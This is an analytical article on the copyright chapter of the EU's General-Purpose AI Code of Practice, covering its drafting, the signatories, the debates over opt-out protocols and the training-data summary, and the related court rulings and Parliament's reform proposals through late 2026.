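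Only part of that criticism is convincing. The duty to accept complaints had been in the code since the second draft, although the duty to act on them diligently was new. The search engine measure is only an encouragement, and the first draft contained a stricter version. CCIA had a better case on opt-outs, because signatories were promising to follow protocols that nobody had yet chosen.

Google signed the code but complained of "departures from EU copyright law". Rightsholders had said that the third draft "contravenes EU law", meaning that it demanded too little of AI companies. Courts had not yet settled what the law required, so both sides could appeal to it, and the drafters had to write rules for engineers without knowing whose reading would prevail.

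### What users' rights groups wanted

COMMUNIA agreed with rightsholders about opt-outs and with AI companies about outputs. It feared that rules against outputs merely similar to copyrighted works would lead to automatic filters that also block lawful quotation and parody.

COMMUNIA did fairly well on both. It wrote that, in the final opt-out rule, the experts had "finally answered our calls". The output rule now covers infringing reproduction rather than similarity, and providers of open-source models don't have to add a ban to their licences.

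COMMUNIA had less success in widening the scope of the rules. In April 2025 COMMUNIA (2025) pointed out that the opt-out measures applied only to data gathered by crawling the web and asked the drafters to broaden them, but the drafters did not. Open Future, the foundation that had met Peukert in February, similarly objected that the third draft did not cover the downloading of pirated books. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a collection of 7.5 million pirated books that included at least two of the group's own.

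### The training-data summary

Authors wanted above all to know whether a model had been trained on their work. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that without "full title-by-title transparency" writers could not file complaints or check whether companies respected their opt-outs.

Peukert and Castets-Renard could not give them this, because the AI Office wrote the template for the training-data summary itself. It published the template in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, providers must describe the public and private datasets they used and name all the large public ones. For material scraped from the web, they must give the names of their crawlers, the collection period, the type of content and the top 10% of domains scraped. Small and medium-sized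 firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A large provider that scraped a million domains would list 100,000 of them, while a small firm that scraped as many would list 1,000. An illustrator whose own website is among the other 900,000 can't tell from the large provider's list whether her site was scraped. If her pictures are on a big platform that is listed, she learns that the company scraped the platform, but not whether it took her pictures. The template may suit a national newspaper better, since it has its own domain and probably knows what it published there.

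In their July statement, the rightsholders rejected any claim that the template would provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used. In their March statement, they had argued that providers could disclose the details with "little technical or financial effort" and should not be able to hide infringements behind trade secrets. The industry paper on the second draft warned instead that even summary disclosures would endanger trade secrets and the security of models.

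As a compromise, the Commission recommended that providers tell rightsholders, on request, about the use of their works on specific domains. This would help the illustrator a good deal, but it is voluntary. The Commission has since said it will explore whether rightsholders need other ways to get the information.

### How much the Commission decided

Peukert says that the chairs were free to adopt rules that most stakeholders rejected, and that they did so. This seems at first to conflict with the university's article, which draws on his experience and says the Commission's influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated". The Commission's hierarchy cleared every draft before it came out and sometimes gave detailed feedback. The article attributes the two-month delay mainly to coordination between the drafters, the AI Office and other departments, including the one for copyright.

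Both statements can be true, because they concern different people. The chairs didn't need publishers or AI companies to agree to any particular sentence, but they needed the Commission to publish the text and give it legal effect. The Commission needed the chairs because it had promised a code written by independent experts. Peukert says the Commission didn't always welcome the chairs' drafting. He also says the final text already reflected the "red lines" of the chairs, the providers and the Commission, since the signatures and official approval could not otherwise have followed within three weeks.

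The Commission's aims on copyright are less clear. In public, it stressed keeping burdens low. In February 2025, after criticism from Meta and Google, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The US government was also pressing for lighter rules, and Euronews (2025) reported that its mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Yet the final copyright chapter was stricter than the third draft in several places, which suggests that the Commission did not simply give way to the companies. Because the chairs are bound by confidentiality, outsiders cannot trace individual changes to the Commission.

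The Commission could also give an adequate code "general validity" across the EU, as Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) point out in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. The Act doesn't define the term, but Peukert thinks general validity would make the Code the only way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that hadn't signed. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to use this power if the big companies refused to sign, because they thought companies were using their signatures as a bargaining chip.

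The Commission chose the milder option and found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties took effect. This let signatories rely on the Code and left other companies free to comply in their own way. The rightsholders had said in March that the third draft failed the adequacy test and should not be approved without substantial improvements. They didn't think the final version fixed its problems.

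### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the Code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an "over-reach" and said other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Star, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

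xAI signed up only to the safety part of the code. The AI Act lets providers of less advanced models sign up only to the transparency and copyright duties, but it does not expressly allow a provider to choose only the safety part. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway, and xAI has to show by other means that it meets its copyright duties. In March, Kutterer and Karathanasis had proposed separate codes for the different subjects, and Peukert thinks there are now three codes in practice.

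Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. On 18 July its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet 2025). Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* reports that he also called it "over-reach". His statement did not single out copyright. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta had already announced in February that it would not sign, so the final wording may have made little difference to its decision.

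Meeting Peukert was a poor predictor of whether a company would sign the code. Of the eight AI companies named in his diary, only Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in September 2026. The list had 21 names, noted xAI separately and still did not include Meta. In April 2026 it had 28 names. Eight of those had since been removed, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had been added. The Commission gave no reason for the removals on its list, which still included all the large AI companies that had signed.

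## How have the rules fared since publication, and what have their authors argued?

Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter commits signatories to obey machine-readable opt-outs besides robots.txt, but only once a standards body adopts them or rightsholders and AI providers generally agree on them. Nobody had agreed on any when the Code came out in July 2025. Fifteen months later, *Key Issues* (2026), a submission by the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons, still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs.

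### The search for opt-out protocols

The Commission began looking for protocols with a consultation that opened on 1 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Launches Consultations on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions* gave the closing date as 9 January 2026, and the Greek copyright organisation OPI later reported an extension to 23 January.

The consultation asked how workable the various opt-out methods were and how many people used them. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, participants in follow-up workshops would try to agree on a common list. The Commission would then publish the list and review it at least every two years. It expected both signatories and other providers covered by the AI Act to respect the listed protocols. So a company like Meta, which refused to sign the Code, might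 still have to explain why it ignored a listed protocol.

CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, reports in *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* that the consultation covered seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. CEPIC attended the first workshop, on 2 June 2026. The Commission then published a summary report, which CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) calls an important step in the discussion. The technology trade association CCIA was less positive about the process. In *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post from 2 September, it says that stakeholders disagreed "across the board" and that the Commission delayed the second workshop as a result.

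CCIA thinks none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose. It objects most to two that it says are getting particular attention from the Commission. One is TDMRep, which lets a website declare in machine-readable form that it reserves its text and data mining rights. CCIA complains that French publishers developed TDMRep through a community group of the web consortium W3C, and that it isn't an official W3C standard. The other, CAWG, is named after the Creator Assertions Working Group and puts the reservation in each file's metadata. CCIA objects that people can alter metadata, that files routinely lose it as they move around the web, and that it can't reliably show who owns a work.

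CEPIC had already taken the opposite position on metadata in its feedback after the June workshop. It wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata because the information travels with the picture. The news and photography industries have embedded this metadata in picture files for more than 20 years. CEPIC sees it as a complement to robots.txt and TDMRep, which depend on where the picture is hosted. IPTC, which maintains the standard, said in its own response that it had already created a data-mining field for photographs.

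CCIA is right that metadata often goes missing, so crawlers that rely on it will miss some opt-outs. That is a weak reason to ignore an opt-out that is still in the file, which may be the only signal a photographer controls when her picture appears on other people's websites. The objection about ownership is stronger, because a developer can't easily tell whether the person who added a reservation had the right to, although a developer who wrongly obeys one loses only the use of a picture.

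The Commission also left technology trade associations out of the workshops, and CCIA complains that AI developers were underrepresented as a result. Rightsholders had made much the same complaint about the drafting of the Code, when AI companies had workshops to themselves. CCIA adds that the Commission may facilitate talks but shouldn't impose standards of its own. Measure 1.3 supports this position, because a protocol that no standards body has adopted needs general agreement. That requirement gives the AI industry something close to a veto, and as long as providers disagree, the firmer commitment that rightsholders won in the final text applies to very little.

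CCIA would prefer to leave the work to bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is responsible for the robots.txt standard. Signatories have already committed to follow later versions of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be workable for AI companies and content providers. That could make the file more expressive, but presumably the website's owner would still be the only one able to edit it.

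A registry might help people opt out when they control neither the website nor the file, such as a songwriter whose music is on somebody else's platform. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes a study of a registry based on digital fingerprints, which software computes from the work itself. An AI company could compare the files it has collected with the registry and remove any that match. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the study found that such technology could help creators opt out effectively because it recognises content even after someone has shared, reformatted or renamed it.

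The Commission presents the registry as an additional way to opt out. It can't easily make registration compulsory, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making the enjoyment of copyright depend on formalities.

### Supervision by the AI Office

The AI Office meets the companies that signed the Code in the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to carry it out. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office went through the crawler rules in Measure 1.3, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. CADE adds that providers should make the information about their crawlers and opt-out measures public, which supports the reading of Measure 1.3 as a duty to publish.

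The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect the following month. The Commission says the office supervises all providers' compliance with Article 53 and will check whether their training-data summaries follow the template. Publication should make some of this supervision easier, because website owners can compare a company's published crawler names with the visits in their server logs. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether a company has adequate safeguards against infringing outputs.

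The Commission has promised a study on how technology can prevent, detect and remove infringing AI-generated content without affecting lawful uses. It intends the results to help companies carry out Measure 1.4, the copyright chapter's rule on outputs. The measure calls for "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards without naming any, so the results could significantly affect what signatories do.

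### Peukert on how the Code came about

Since the drafting ended, Peukert has written about it as a scholar. His main criticisms are that it was rushed and that it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

Peukert attributes the rush to technology. The release of ChatGPT pushed the legislature to regulate generative AI quickly, with tight deadlines for the details, and digital tools made it possible to meet them. The drafters met almost entirely online, often at short notice and across several time zones, and received hundreds of written submissions through a web platform. Peukert warns that law made at this speed can be unclear or incomplete.

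On responsibility, he points out that the chairs wrote the text, providers decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board decided whether it was adequate. Nobody controlled all of these steps, and there was no formal vote. He considers the approval by the Commission and the Board the strongest source of the Code's legitimacy.

He nevertheless thinks the Code's completion just before the duties applied proves that the AI Act sets the right incentives for this kind of rule-making. That seems too generous, because drafters can meet a deadline by leaving difficult questions for later, as they did with the opt-out protocols.

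### Peukert on what copyright law allows

In April 2026 Peukert gave lectures in Tokyo and Kraków on copyright law itself. Peukert (2026), in *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law*, the Kraków lecture, argues that courts should interpret copyright law so that it fits with the AI Act. He draws four conclusions:

- AI training can qualify as permitted text and data mining.
- Only technical protocols that crawlers can read count as "machine-readable" opt-outs.
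- An AI model is not an infringing copy of the protected works in its training data.
- A provider's liability for infringing outputs extends only to a failure to take adequate preventive measures.

He wrote separate papers in 2026 on whether the model is a copy and on liability for outputs.

Peukert raises the objection that copyright law and the AI Act are different laws. He replies that they overlap, that the Act expressly refers to copyright, and that both seek a fair balance between a high level of copyright protection and innovation in AI. Article 7 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also requires the EU to keep its policies consistent. In December 2025, in a case between the Commission and Poland, the Court of Justice held that courts must ensure the unity and consistency of EU law.

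His argument is strongest for AI training. According to Recital 105 of the Act, model developers may use text and data mining "extensively" to gather and analyse content, but need permission where rightsholders have opted out. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to respect those opt-outs. It would be odd for the legislature to impose this duty if the exception never covered model training.

Peukert relies on the Act to address whether a model is a copy of its training data. The Act allows providers to sell models trained on unlicensed content, and requires them to summarise what they used but not to show a licence for it. If a model contained infringing copies, anyone who copied or distributed it in the EU could need the rightsholders' permission, even if it was trained elsewhere. Peukert said in Tokyo that a model doesn't store its training data, although its parameters can represent some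 of it, which computer scientists call memorisation.

Peukert's argument is weaker for opt-outs and outputs, because there he draws on Measures 1.3 and 1.4 of the Code. The Code is voluntary and can't change copyright law, and Peukert helped write it. If judges used the Code to interpret the 2019 directive, it would also affect rightsholders who had rejected it. His conclusion on opt-outs goes further than Measure 1.3, which leaves open whether a ban on AI training in a publisher's terms of use is valid, whereas Peukert thinks such a ban would not be machine-readable.

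His position on outputs is also in some tension with the contrast he drew in 2024 between copyright, where every infringement triggers remedies, and the AI Act, which only requires procedures that work on the whole. If providers were liable only for inadequate safeguards, copyright would work more like the AI Act. That has a practical justification, since no safeguard will stop every infringing output, but a songwriter could then find her lyrics in a chatbot's answer and have no claim against its provider.

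Consistency could also help rightsholders, because Recital 106 addresses training abroad. The slides of the Kraków lecture end with the unanswered question of whether the recital is a valid argument for applying EU copyright law to copying in other countries. If the AI Act can limit copyright in providers' favour, Peukert would need to explain why it can't also extend copyright in rightsholders' favour.

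Little is public about Castets-Renard's views on these questions, so Peukert's four conclusions can't be taken as the position of both drafters.

### What the courts have made of these questions

Peukert's lectures contrast two rulings from 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics brought by the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, the Munich I Regional Court held that a model can itself contain reproductions of protected works. According to Peukert, it also held OpenAI directly liable for infringing outputs. In *Getty v Stability AI*, brought by the picture agency against the maker of an image generator, the High Court in London took the opposite view on whether a model can contain reproductions.

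The Munich ruling contradicts him on two of his four points, and the London ruling supports him on one. The Munich ruling carries more weight for EU law because the London court applied the law of a country that has left the EU. But the Munich ruling comes from a court of first instance, and neither ruling binds the Court of Justice.

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company runs several Hungarian news and information websites. It alleges that Google trained the Gemini chatbot's models on its articles, and that between June 2023 and May 2024 the chatbot reproduced them and made them available to the public. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

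Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. It advises the Court but doesn't bind the judges. He recommends that they decline to answer the training questions. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he sees no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and he doesn't regard training as an "online use" of press publications, the use covered by the publishers' special right.

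In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar discusses training at length but warns that he will sometimes offer "a provisional view only". He applies the three-step test, an international rule that allows copyright exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightsholder. He finds no such conflict or harm in applying the text and data mining exception to AI training. This appears to support Peukert on training, where his argument was already strongest.

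Szpunar's main advice is about retrieval-augmented generation, in which Gemini retrieves live web pages, such as news articles, and uses them to answer a user's question. He concludes that this can infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes these as scraping past a paywall and giving answers that follow an article's wording so closely that readers can skip the article. Anyone may still use the facts in an article.

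The opinion doesn't settle whether Peukert is right about outputs, because he was mainly concerned with works that a model has memorised, while Szpunar considered articles that a chatbot fetches on request and a right that belongs only to press publishers. The difference also matters for the Code, because its crawling rules apply to text and data mining and model training, so they may not cover a chatbot that retrieves an article only to answer a question.

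### Parliament's resolution and the copyright review

The European Parliament wants to change the law instead of waiting for courts to interpret it. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, members called current copyright law "insufficient" for licensing protected works to generative AI and asked for an additional legal framework.

They welcomed the copyright chapter's "direction of travel" but noted "remaining shortcomings". They praised its commitments on "dataset documentation", although Peukert and Castets-Renard had dropped the proposed records of data sources after the first draft. They also urged signatories to publish their copyright policies, handle complaints within fixed time limits and offer effective redress. These requests go beyond what the final text requires.

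Under the resolution's boldest proposal, courts would presume that a provider had used a rightsholder's work if the provider hadn't fully met new transparency duties, and the provider would have to prove otherwise. In Parliament's version, those duties would include an itemised list of the protected works used. If a company broke them, an illustrator who couldn't find her website in its training-data summary would no longer have to show that the company had scraped it. Google and Microsoft objected to a reversed burden of proof during the drafting of the Code, and this proposal would go much further than the checks they opposed then.

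Parliament also wants EU copyright law to apply to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and wants to keep models that don't comply off the market. On payment, it favours voluntary collective licences for each sector and rejects a global licence in return for a flat fee. In Tokyo, Peukert listed the presumption, collective licensing and a statutory right to remuneration as reform proposals.

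The Commission welcomed the resolution but promised only to explore changes to copyright law, new measures to help with licensing and ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement. It expected the Court of Justice to clarify the scope of the text and data mining exception in *Like Company*. If the judges follow Szpunar and reject the training questions, they won't do so in this case.

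In May 2026 the European Commission opened a call for evidence on possible changes to copyright law and on how the 2019 directive has worked (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* reports that a legislative proposal could follow in 2027. The call drew 442 responses, and MLex described opinion as "stubbornly divided" over how to protect rightsholders while giving AI developers the data they need.

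A more detailed consultation followed at the end of September. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) lists its four subjects as AI, live-event piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research. The questions on AI cover licensing, enforcement and imitations of performers, according to the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*. Responses were due by 3 November, the day Szpunar delivered his opinion, so most respondents wrote theirs without knowing what he would advise.
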